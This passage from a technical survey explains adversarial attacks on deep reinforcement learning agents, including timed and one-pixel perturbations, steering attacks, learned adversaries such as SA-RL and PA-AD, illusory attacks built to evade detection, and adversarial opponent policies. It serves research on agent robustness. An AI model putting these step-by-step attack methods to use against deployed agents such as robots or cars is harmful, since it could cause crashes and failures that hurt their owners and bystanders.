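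Both measures also depend on the scale of the probabilities. The Pong agent described earlier had Q-values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, which give a gap of 0.14 and an entropy of 0.99. If we divide the Q-values by 0.1 before the softmax, the gap becomes 0.92, although the agent and the game are the same. A threshold that suits one agent may therefore select almost no frames for another. Qu and colleagues saw this with DQN agents, whose returns held fairly steady in some games until the entropy threshold was close to 1.

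The value rule has a different weakness, because a high value means that things are going well, whether or not the next action matters. After the agent in Pong has hit a winning shot, the value is high, but nothing the agent does before the point ends will change the result. When the agent is about to lose a point, the value may be low even though the right move would save the point.

### How much damage the timed attacks do

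Lin and colleagues tested their rule on A3C and DQN agents in five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. They used a method by Carlini and Wagner instead of FGSM. It is slower, and it searches for a small perturbation that produces a chosen output, in this case the agent's least preferred action. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them.

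This shows that most of the perturbations in an every-frame attack are unnecessary. The comparison was with attacking every frame, not a random quarter of them, so it doesn't show whether the rule picks better frames than chance.

Kos and Song came closer to that comparison, using FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ on an A3C agent playing Pong. Perturbing every tenth frame used about 125 perturbations per episode and was not very effective. Their value rule, with a threshold of 1.4, used about 120 and did much more damage. Because the two counts were nearly equal, the difference in damage must come mostly from the timing, though they tested only one game.

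They also tried computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. An attacker can therefore save most of the computation without choosing when to attack, but must still alter every frame.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared both timed attacks with FGSM applied to every frame. The table gives average scores in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In the black-box tests, the attacker computed the perturbations on a substitute agent.

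| Attack | DQN, white-box | PPO, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 426.6 | 355.8 | 426.6 |
| FGSM on every frame | 34.3 | 40.6 | 118.3 | 130.3 |
| Kos and Song's rule | 31.5 | 38.4 | 88.5 | 95.4 |
| Lin and colleagues' rule | 57.7 | 44.4 | 68.3 | 69.2 |

When the attacker had full access to the agent, the value rule did about as much damage as attacking every frame, and the preference rule did slightly less. On an unknown agent, both timed attacks did more damage than FGSM on every frame. Timing may not fully explain this, because Lin and colleagues' attack, at least in its original form, also computes its perturbations differently.

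### Random noise and retraining

Kos and Song also checked whether the agent was sensitive to any disturbance. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected it, while noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced its score. FGSM succeeded with far smaller changes, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size.

They then trained the agent further while adding either random noise or FGSM perturbations to every frame. Once it played well again, they stopped training and attacked it with FGSM at $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. With enough noise or perturbation during retraining, the agent became resistant to FGSM perturbations, including ones larger or smaller than those it had trained on.

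This is a weak test of a defence, since FGSM was the only attack, and Kos and Song say that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still work. They also mapped which action the agent would choose as they perturbed a single frame in the direction of the attack and in a random direction. Small perturbations changed the action before retraining, and the map seemed even more fragmented afterwards, which is another reason for caution.

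### One pixel in a few frames

Qu and colleagues combined the one-pixel attack on image classifiers with choosing when to attack. Their attacker can see the agent's action probabilities but not its weights, and can change only a few pixels in selected frames.

Let $o$ be the action the agent prefers on the clean frame. The attacker looks for a perturbation that maximizes

$$D = \max_{j \ne o}\, p_j(s+\delta) - p_o(s+\delta),$$

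the highest probability of any other action minus the probability of the original one. This is the margin from the few-pixel attacks with its sign reversed, computed from probabilities. If $D$ is positive, some other action has overtaken the original.

Each candidate consists of a position and a new grey value for every pixel the attacker may change. A genetic algorithm, which improves a population by selection and recombination, then searches as follows:

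1. Compute the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. If it is not below the threshold, leave the frame alone.
2. Create 10 random candidates, apply each to the frame, and query the policy to compute $D$.
3. Keep the best two candidates unchanged.
4. Create eight new ones. Half combine the first part of one candidate with the second part of another, and half are copies with small random changes.
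5. Repeat from the scoring step until $D$ is positive or the attack has used 400 queries.

Suppose a Breakout agent gives "right" a probability of 0.70 and "left" 0.20, so $D$ is −0.50. One candidate changes these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.40, which raises $D$ to −0.05. A descendant of that candidate changes them to 0.40 and 0.48. This raises $D$ to 0.08, so the agent moves left and the search stops.

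The limit of 400 queries is about a hundredth of the number allowed per image in the one-pixel attack on classifiers. Even so, an attacker who used all 400 on every decision an Atari agent makes would need 6,000 queries per second.

Consecutive frames look alike, so an attacker can reuse earlier solutions. Qu and colleagues added the solution from the previously attacked frame to the starting population and compared this with a fully random start, using four frames from each of six games and ten runs per frame. Reusing the solution generally made the search succeed much sooner. On some frames, it led easily to a successful perturbation where a random start never found one, and sometimes the old solution worked without further search. *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice* (2024), which uses this attack as a test problem for evolutionary algorithms, cites later research that exploits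 the similarity between frames to compute perturbations faster.

### What one pixel did to the agents

Qu and colleagues attacked agents trained with DQN, PPO, A2C or ACKTR to play Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider. When they set the entropy threshold to the average entropy over all frames, changing four pixels or fewer ruined the agents' play in most games. Changing two pixels reduced the DQN agent's score on Qbert from about 10,000 to 0. On Breakout, changing one pixel cut the score by more than half for all four training methods.

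In the most restricted test, the attacker changed one pixel in only a few frames of Breakout. The DQN agent's average score fell from 224 to 13.7 with an average of six altered frames out of about 535. The PPO agent's score also fell sharply, with 27 altered frames.

The rules of Breakout help explain how six frames can be enough. The player has five lives and loses one each time the ball gets past the paddle, so six frames is about one per life. An attacker who causes a miss soon after each new ball ends the game before the agent can score much. The attack would probably need more frames in a game without lives, or in one where the agent can win back what it loses. The choice of game also affects the 1% figure, because ending the episode early increases the share of frames the attack alters.

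Qu and colleagues show how few changes can ruin an agent's play. But they report no comparison with the same number of randomly chosen frames, so their results don't show how much the entropy rule contributed.

### A changed action is not always a worse one

Qu and colleagues prove that if $D$ is positive, an agent that always takes its most probable action will change its action. This result is correct and follows almost directly from the definition of $D$. They then argue from Bellman's principle of optimality that a different action must lower the return. Under this principle, whatever the first decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the resulting state.

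That step does not follow. If the agent plays perfectly and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then continuing to play perfectly, switching from action $o$ to action $p$ once costs

$$Q^*(s,o) - Q^*(s,p) \ge 0 .$$

The cost can't be negative, but it can be zero, as when the ball in Pong is far away.

Trained agents also make mistakes, and an attack can correct them. For example, a perturbation can make a Breakout agent move toward the ball when it was about to move away. The attack might therefore raise the score on some frames, even though it lowers the score overall.

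Sometimes the new action has the same effect as the old one. Pong has six available actions, but Kos and Song found that they have only three distinct effects: moving up, moving down and doing nothing. An attack could make $D$ positive by switching the agent from one "up" action to the other, and the paddle would move as before. These duplicates also distort the timing rules. An agent that puts all its probability on moving up, split evenly between the two "up" actions, has an entropy of 0.39 instead of 0. An attacker with a threshold of 0.3 would skip that frame.

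The proof also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. If an agent instead samples its actions according to their probabilities, and the attack gives another action a probability of 0.48 and the original action 0.40, the agent still takes the original action 40% of the time.

Lin and colleagues avoid part of the problem by forcing the action the agent ranks lowest. This should do more harm than forcing an arbitrary action, provided the agent ranks even its bad options correctly.

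### Confidence is a rough guide to danger

The gap and entropy rules both assume that an agent is confident when its choice matters. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) also proposed using low entropy to find the moments when a robot's choice matters most, which they wanted to show to people. But they pointed out that an agent trained only to maximize reward may be nearly certain of its action in every state. They therefore used a training method that also rewards randomness, so that the agent commits to an action only when it has a reason to. Even then, they found it more reliable to compare the estimated value of the best action with the average value across all actions.

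Lin and colleagues' preference rule can select poor moments to attack. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied it to a simulated racing car, and it often selected moments when the car was on a straight. The agent strongly prefers to keep going straight there because it earns more reward, but it also has time to correct a mistake. Bends are more dangerous because the car is less stable there.

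In Sun and colleagues' own attack, the attacker trains a model of the environment and uses it to predict where different wrong actions would put the car a few steps later. If one of them would take the car far enough from the centre of the road, the attacker perturbs the observation to cause that action. Altering one step was enough to make the car crash or lose control, while the preference rule needed about 80 of the episode's 400 steps. The difference was smaller in Atari games. Sun and colleagues' attack needed two steps in both Pong and Breakout, while the preference rule needed six in Pong and five in Breakout. The attacker has to know the task well enough to define damage, for example as distance from the centre of the road.

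Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well the gap predicts harm. They replaced the agent's next $n$ actions with random ones, let it play on, and recorded how much reward it lost on average. They compared this loss with a version of the gap based on Q-values or log probabilities. In Pong and Beamrider, the relationship was weak and noisy. Random actions did no harm at many moments with a large gap but greatly reduced the reward at some moments with a modest gap.

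The gap was still informative. Grushin and colleagues used it to estimate how many random actions the agent could take at each moment before losing more than a set amount of reward. For one Beamrider agent, 47% of its losses came at the 5% of moments with the smallest estimates. An attacker who relies on the gap should do better than chance on an agent like this one, but will waste some perturbations and miss some good moments to attack.

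Shen and colleagues found that their search agents were less certain at decisive points, whereas Qu and colleagues assume that agents are more certain there. The difference may be partly due to how Shen and colleagues measured importance, which was by letting the agent choose again from its own options. An agent that is certain makes the same choice every time, so the moment looks unimportant by this measure, even if an attacker could cause a disaster by forcing a different action. The effect of actions the agent would never normally take is more relevant to an attacker.

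Some newer agents may also be harder to disturb by altering a single frame. *CIVA* (2026) describes agents that combine many observations into a running memory, which smooths out isolated pixel noise. An attacker may then have to keep up the perturbation over several frames, even if they choose the moment well.

### Steering the agent to a chosen state

An attacker may want something more specific than a low score, such as a car hitting a particular obstacle. Lin and colleagues designed a second attack for this purpose, which they call the enchanting attack. It tries to bring the agent from its current state to a target state $s_g$ in $H$ steps:

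1. Train a model that predicts future frames from the current one and a sequence of actions.
2. Sample 2,000 action sequences of length $H$ and predict where each would lead.
3. Keep the 400 sequences whose final frames are closest to the target, and sample new sequences that resemble them. Do this for five rounds.
4. Take the first action of the best sequence, and perturb the agent's observation so that it chooses that action.
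5. Observe what happens, then plan again from the new state.

Replanning after every step lets the attacker recover when the agent does not take the intended action or the prediction is wrong. But the attacker must predict 10,000 futures (five rounds of 2,000 sequences) for each action the agent takes, which is a lot of computation to finish between frames.

To test the attack, Lin and colleagues saved a game at one of ten points, played random actions for $H$ steps, and used the resulting state as the target. They then restored the saved game and tried to steer the agent to the target. In three of the five games, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. It did worse on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model predicted future frames less accurately.

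These targets were probably easier than the ones a real attacker would choose. Random actions often cancel out, so some targets may have been close to the starting point, and Lin and colleagues do not say how often an agent would have reached them without an attack. They also counted an attack as successful if the final image was close enough to the target image. In a game like Pong, two images can be almost identical even when the ball, which covers only a few pixels, is in a different position, and that position decides who wins the point.

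Later methods train the attacker in advance instead of planning during the game. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) made simulated robot arms do the opposite of what they had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. Across 16 combinations of task and goal, their attack succeeded in 72.5% to 99% of episodes.

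## Adversaries that learn to lower the agent's return

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and the agent has three actions. Actions a and b earn 1 and 0 respectively, and both leave the agent in the same state. Action c earns 0.8 but moves the agent to a state where it can earn nothing more. Without an attack, the agent chooses a every time and its return is 10. If an attacker can force one wrong action and considers only the next reward, it forces b, which reduces the return to 9. If it plans ahead, it forces c at the first step, which reduces the return to 0.8.

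The best action to force depends on how much of the episode is left and on what the attacker can do later. At the last step, forcing the trap, c, lowers the agent's return by only 0.2, while forcing b lowers it by 1, so a planner would force b. If the attacker could alter all ten observations, forcing b every time would leave a return of 0, which is less than the 0.8 left by the trap.

An attacker could find this trap by forcing the action with the lowest Q-value. At the first step, accurate Q-values would be 10 for a, 9 for b and 0.8 for c. But these values assume that nobody interferes afterwards. If the agent had an action d instead of c, d could earn 1 and lead to a ledge, where the agent can keep earning 1 per step but one wrong step earns nothing and ends the episode. The Q-value of d would be 10, the same as for a, so this attacker would never force it. With two attacks, an attacker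 that plans ahead would force the agent onto the ledge and then off it, for a return of 1, while forcing b twice would leave 8.

The path with the lowest return can include some of the agent's own best moves. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example on a grid where one square has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of −1. The routes to both squares pass through the same point and leave it by the same move. An attack that diverts the agent from its preferred action at every step prevents that move, so the agent never reaches the penalty. A timed attack can avoid interfering at that point but can still fail on another grid, because it does not choose which wrong action the agent takes.

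A learned adversary avoids these mistakes through practice. It is a model trained to choose perturbations that lower the victim's return over whole episodes.

### An environment that keeps its true state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The adversarial version puts an attacker between the environment and the agent:

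1. The environment is in a true state $s$.
2. The attacker replaces it with an observation $\hat s$ from $B(s)$, the set of alterations that the budget allows.
3. The agent chooses an action with the probabilities $\pi(a \mid \hat s)$, as though $\hat s$ were real.
4. The environment works out the reward and the next state from $s$ and that action.

Let $V(s)$ be the victim's expected return from state $s$ under the worst possible attack. It satisfies

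$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $p$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, $R$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The altered observation appears only in the victim's policy. Everything else depends on the true state. The term $V(s')$ is what a short-sighted attacker leaves out.

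This equation has the same form as the one for an agent's best policy, with a minimum in place of a maximum. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a fixed victim, the best attack solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's action is the altered observation, its reward is the negative of the victim's, and the victim is part of the environment. A best attack therefore always exists, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. For a problem with few states, one can compute it exactly by applying the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

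The proof assumes that the victim's policy never changes and depends only on the current observation. It also limits the size of each alteration but not the number of attacks. The proof covers the ten-step example if the state also records how many steps and attacks are left.

### A victim with no best policy

The victim's problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states arranged in a circle, where the agent can either stay or move to the next state. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The attacker can make any state look like any other. The table gives the expected return from each starting state under the best attack, with $\gamma = 0.99$.

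| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random, half and half | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attack, the first policy is perfect, with a return of 100 from every state. The attacker reduces this return to zero by showing the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in any other state. The random policy chooses actions without using the observed state, so the attacker can't affect it.

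In an ordinary decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state, and it never needs to act at random. Here no such policy exists. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always stay, whatever it observes, because the attacker could exploit any observation that might make it move. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from state 1, where the random policy earns 50, so a designer has to decide which starting states matter more.

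An agent that remembers earlier observations may escape this trade-off. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross a small grid with traps, using a table of values instead of a neural network. An attacker who could shift the agent's apparent position by one square sent it into a trap again and again. Since there was no network with misleading gradients, the weakness was in the policy itself. A policy with eight memory states earned almost the full reward against the same fixed attacker.

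The 2020 paper also bounds the damage an attacker can do. The loss of return is at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that the attacker can cause, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The constant is

$$2\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\max|R| .$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is 19,802, while no policy can earn more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by at most about half a percentage point. It still led to a simple attack, called maximal action difference (MAD), which uses PGD-style steps with added noise to find the observation that changes the victim's action the most. MAD considers only the immediate change in action, which may do little harm even when it is large.

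### Robust Sarsa

An attacker who can estimate how good each action is can look for harmful changes instead of large ones. An earlier attack used the critic, a value network that some agents train alongside their policy. But the critic may be inaccurate, and in agents trained with PPO it rates only states, not actions. Minimizing its rating of the altered observation finds an observation that would be bad if it were real, but seeing it may not make the agent take a bad action.

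Robust Sarsa, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, trains a new value network for the attack:

1. Run the victim without an attack. At each step, record the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$, the next state $s'$ and the next action $a'$.
2. Train a network $Q$ so that $Q(s,a)$ comes close to $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$. This is the Sarsa method, named after those five items.
3. During the same training, penalise the network if a slight change to the action changes its value a lot.
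4. To attack, start from the true state and take several gradient steps on the observation, each of which lowers the value of the action that the victim would choose.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the update in the last step is

$$\hat s \leftarrow \Pi\big(\hat s - \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\hat s}\, Q(s, \pi(\hat s)))\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns the observation to the allowed set. This is PGD with a learned measure of harm. The value network receives the true state $s$, and the altered observation $\hat s$ enters only through the victim's action.

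Step 3 includes a penalty because the attacker's value network can have adversarial examples of its own. For example, a slightly weaker push of a robot's leg might make no real difference, but the network might assign it a very low value. The gradient would then lead the attacker to that harmless action. The penalty makes the network smoother, which reduces such errors.

In the original tests, the victims were simulated robots trained with PPO, and Robust Sarsa was much stronger than the other attacks on some of them. The two-legged Walker2d had a return of 4,620 without an attack, 4,589 under the critic-based attack, 4,469 under MAD and 914 under Robust Sarsa. The difference between MAD and Robust Sarsa was small for the Humanoid, whose return fell from 5,271 without an attack to 1,140 under MAD and 1,036 under Robust Sarsa.

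Robust Sarsa accounts for longer-term effects than FGSM does, because its value estimates include future rewards. But it learns those estimates from episodes without an attack, so it would not account for the ledge in the earlier example.

### SA-RL: learning the altered observation

The 2021 paper applies the reversed-reward result directly and trains the attacker by reinforcement learning. The paper calls this the "optimal" attack, in quotation marks, and later work calls it SA-RL. Training goes as follows:

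1. The attacker's network reads the true state $s$ and outputs a change for every value in the observation.
2. The program adds the changes and clips the result to the budget.
3. The victim acts on the altered observation, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and a new state.
4. The attacker records a reward of $-r$.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO adjusts the attacker's network, and the cycle repeats.

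The attacker trains under the conditions of the real attack, so it can learn to make early moves that set up later ones. It only has to run the victim and observe what happens, without using the victim's weights or gradients.

The main weakness is the size of the attacker's output. The attacker must choose 11 numbers per step for Hopper, a one-legged robot, but 28,224 for the Pong agent described earlier. It gets only one reward per step to learn which numbers helped.

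### PA-AD: a director and an actor

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, reduced this burden. An altered observation can only hurt the victim by changing its action, so the attacker can learn which action to cause and leave the pixels to a gradient method. Their attack, PA-AD, divides the work between a director, which learns, and an actor, which does not:

1. The director reads the true state and names a target action.
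2. The actor computes the gradient of the victim's preference for that action over the best alternative, and changes the observation by one FGSM step in that direction.
3. The victim acts on the altered observation.
4. The director records the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and a standard reinforcement learning method updates it.

In Pong, the director chooses among six actions instead of setting 28,224 values. It also learns what the actor can achieve. If the director picks action c in the opening example but the budget is too small, the victim still chooses a. The director records −1 and eventually learns to pick a different action in that state.

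These steps apply to a victim that always takes its top-rated action. If the victim samples its actions, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, such as away from "up" and toward "down", and the actor shifts them as far that way as it can. Sun and colleagues prove that the director doesn't need to choose a distance. When the probabilities in one state move along a straight line, the victim's expected return only rises or only falls, so the lowest reachable return is always at one end of the reachable part of the line.

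They also prove that the best director, paired with a perfect actor, produces the strongest attack within the budget. In practice, one FGSM step only approximates a perfect actor, and training may not find the best director.

Qiaoben and colleagues instead start by training a deceptive policy that seeks the lowest reward in the environment. They then perturb the victim's observations to make it imitate this policy. The perturbation budget may be too small to make the victim take the policy's actions, so the theoretical advantage over earlier attacks holds only at a suitable noise level.

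### How much planning added

The table combines the results of the two 2021 papers on simulated robots trained with PPO. Each figure is the average return over 50 episodes, and the budget applies to observations scaled to a common range.

| Robot | Values observed | ε | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
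| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Planning can make an attack more damaging. On HalfCheetah and Ant, Robust Sarsa stopped the robots from making progress, which left them with a small positive return, while SA-RL made them run the wrong way, which made their return negative. PA-AD did far more damage than SA-RL on Ant, which has the largest observation, but less on HalfCheetah.

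Part of SA-RL's lead over Robust Sarsa may come from extra attempts. For each agent, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers with different settings and reported the lowest return, compared with 30 versions of Robust Sarsa. Robust Sarsa was still the stronger attack on five of the 28 agents in their full results. An optimal attack could never do worse than Robust Sarsa, so SA-RL's training must have stopped short of the optimum on those agents. Four of the five had a memory, which breaks one of the assumptions behind the proof, though the attacker also had a memory to compensate.

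The Atari results allow a more direct comparison with FGSM, which here means Huang and colleagues' method of pushing the agent away from its preferred action. Another attack tries to force the action with the lowest Q-value. All the victims are DQN agents, and each figure is an average over 1,000 episodes.

| Game | ε | No attack | FGSM | FGSM with momentum | Lowest Q-value | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
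| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 775 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 26 | 88 | 202 | 0 |

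PA-AD also produced the lowest average score in six further tests on agents trained with A2C. Its actor takes a single FGSM step, so its advantage over plain FGSM probably comes mostly from the choice of action. The advantage varies a lot between games. In RoadRunner, PA-AD reduced the score from 46,278 to 0, while FGSM reduced it to 17,012, but in Seaquest PA-AD did no better than FGSM with momentum.

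RoadRunner was the only game in which targeting the action with the lowest Q-value lowered the agent's return more than FGSM did. With such small perturbation budgets, the attack may often fail to produce that exact action, and the agent may then act as it would have without the attack. SA-RL hardly worked, although it trained for as many steps as PA-AD.

None of these budgets is larger than the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used, and the one for Pong is a fifth of that. Planning helps less when the budget is larger. At 1/255, about 20 times the Pong budget, ten steps of PGD reduced the scores of Zhang and colleagues' DQN agents to −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway, the lowest those games allow. A planned attack is most useful when a simple one still leaves the agent some return, as with a small budget or an agent that has had some training against attacks.

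### Attacks that look normal to the agent

Limiting the size of each change does not guarantee that an attack goes unnoticed. Each frame of an attacked video game might look normal while the ball jumps between frames in a way the game never allows. A victim with a model of how its environment behaves could detect this and switch to a safe mode.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore limit how unusual a whole episode looks to the victim. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of the observations and actions that the victim would experience without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under attack $\nu$. The attacker minimizes the victim's return subject to

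$$\text{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \rho}\big[\log \rho(\tau) - \log \rho_\nu(\tau)\big] \le \kappa .$$

Here $\tau$ is one episode as the victim sees it, and $\kappa$ is the limit on detectability. The KL divergence measures how easily a statistical test can tell two distributions apart. When it is zero, the distributions are identical and no test can do better than guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack.

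Their example has a single decision. The environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and each state has a different right action. If the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the victim always earns 1 without an attack. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim then sees state 1 in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. Each attacked episode adds 0.23 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds that something is wrong, so after about 20 episodes the victim would have 100 to 1 evidence that something is wrong.

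An attacker can hide by lying less often. When the true state is 1, it always shows state 2, and when the true state is 2, it shows state 1 half the time. The victim then sees state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, exactly as before. It chooses correctly only in the remaining third of episodes, so its expected return is 1/3. The attacker gives up a third of the possible damage and becomes undetectable. (With the rewards in the original example, this attack leaves 1/6 of the normal return.)

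In longer episodes, each false observation must also be consistent with the earlier ones and the victim's own actions. The attacker must therefore track the victim's history as well as the true state. It also needs some randomness to exploit. If the victim knew the starting state and every action had only one possible result, any false observation would reveal the attack.

Franzmeyer and colleagues train such an attacker by adding a penalty to the reversed reward, equal to the KL divergence times a weight. The weight goes up when the divergence is above the limit, which pushes the attacker to reduce it, and goes down when the divergence is below the limit, which lets the attacker do more harm. Training alternates between updating the attacker and updating the weight.

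They report that these attacks were significantly harder for automated detectors to spot than earlier ones, and a small study with human participants suggested the same. The framework assumes that the victim does not see its true reward while acting. A victim with a separate, reliable measure of success, such as a count of finished tasks, might notice that it kept failing even though everything looked normal.

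### Access and training time

All of these attackers must observe the victim more than once. Most learn from many episodes of its play, but they differ in what they learn and what access they need.

| Attack | What it learns | Needs the victim's gradients | Practises by attacking the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | how good each action is when nobody interferes | yes | no |
| SA-RL | a change to every value in the observation | no | yes |
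| PA-AD | which action to cause in each state | yes | yes |
| Qiaoben and colleagues' attack | a policy that seeks the lowest reward | yes | no |
| Illusory attacks | false observations that fit the victim's history | not necessarily | yes |

SA-RL counts as black-box because it doesn't need the victim's weights, but the attacker still has to read the true state, overwrite the observation and learn the reward at every training step. An attacker with a simulator and a copy of the victim could do this in private, but one with access only to the deployed robot would have to make it fail repeatedly during training, and its owner would probably notice. PA-AD might work on an unknown victim if the attacker trained it on a substitute, but Sun and colleagues did not cover that in their paper.

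Training the attacker takes the most computation. The Hopper agents above trained for 2 million steps. If an attacker needed as many, training 100 attackers with different settings would take 200 million steps for a single victim. Researchers train so many because the result depends heavily on the settings. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 2,328 attackers per agent. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on the simulated robots, PA-AD took less time to train than SA-RL and depended less on its settings.

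The attacks are fast after training. SA-RL's attacker for the simulated robots, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, produces each altered observation in one pass. For each observation, PA-AD runs the director once and computes one gradient through the victim, while Robust Sarsa takes several gradient steps, like PGD.

Some test suites leave out learned adversaries, perhaps partly because of the resources needed to train them. *RoAd-RL*, a library that Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) built for testing reinforcement learning agents, comes with FGSM, PGD and the saliency-map attack that Papernot and colleagues developed for images. None of these attacks learns from the agent's return. Andam and colleagues' library does include learned adversaries.

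## Opponents that defeat an agent without touching its inputs

SA-RL and PA-AD require the attacker to overwrite what the victim sees, which an outsider can rarely do. An outsider can still influence what the victim sees by acting in its environment, as when a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car or a trader places orders that appear in the market data a rival's program reads. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) proposed a threat model in which the attacker is another player in a shared environment, makes only legal moves, and affects the victim's observations only through its own behaviour. An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make the victim fail under these conditions.

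This attacker is limited only by the rules of the game. A pixel budget doesn't apply, because every observation is accurate and the perturbation is zero by any measure. The victim may still see something it never encountered in training.

As with Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker, a victim whose policy $\pi_\nu$ never changes counts as part of the environment. The next state depends on the current state $s$ and on both players' actions, $a_\alpha$ for the adversary and $a_\nu$ for the victim, so from the adversary's side the game becomes

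$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s),$$

where $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state. Unlike an observation attacker, this one also changes the true state. It needs to see only the victim's actions, not its weights.

A high win rate doesn't prove that the victim has a weakness to exploit, because the adversary may simply be better at the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for a circle of results, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. They also measured how much training the adversary used, since anyone can beat a program by training a stronger one for longer.

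### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues used four games between simulated robots. In the clearest case, You Shall Not Pass, a human-shaped runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Earlier research had trained the victims for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against past versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a reward only at the end of each episode.

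In You Shall Not Pass, the trained adversary drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To check that the runner was reacting to what it observed, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in its input with a fixed, typical value. The same adversary then had almost no effect.

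| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | at most 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal opponent but became nearly unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary must therefore have been winning through what the runner observed rather than by blocking its way.

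Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the victims reliably. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time in this game and in the two sumo games, though they won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shootout. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the activity that a normal opponent caused. The adversary caused the least likely activity under that model, but random opponents came close. Unfamiliar activity therefore can't fully explain the adversary's wins, because random opponents also caused it and mostly lost.

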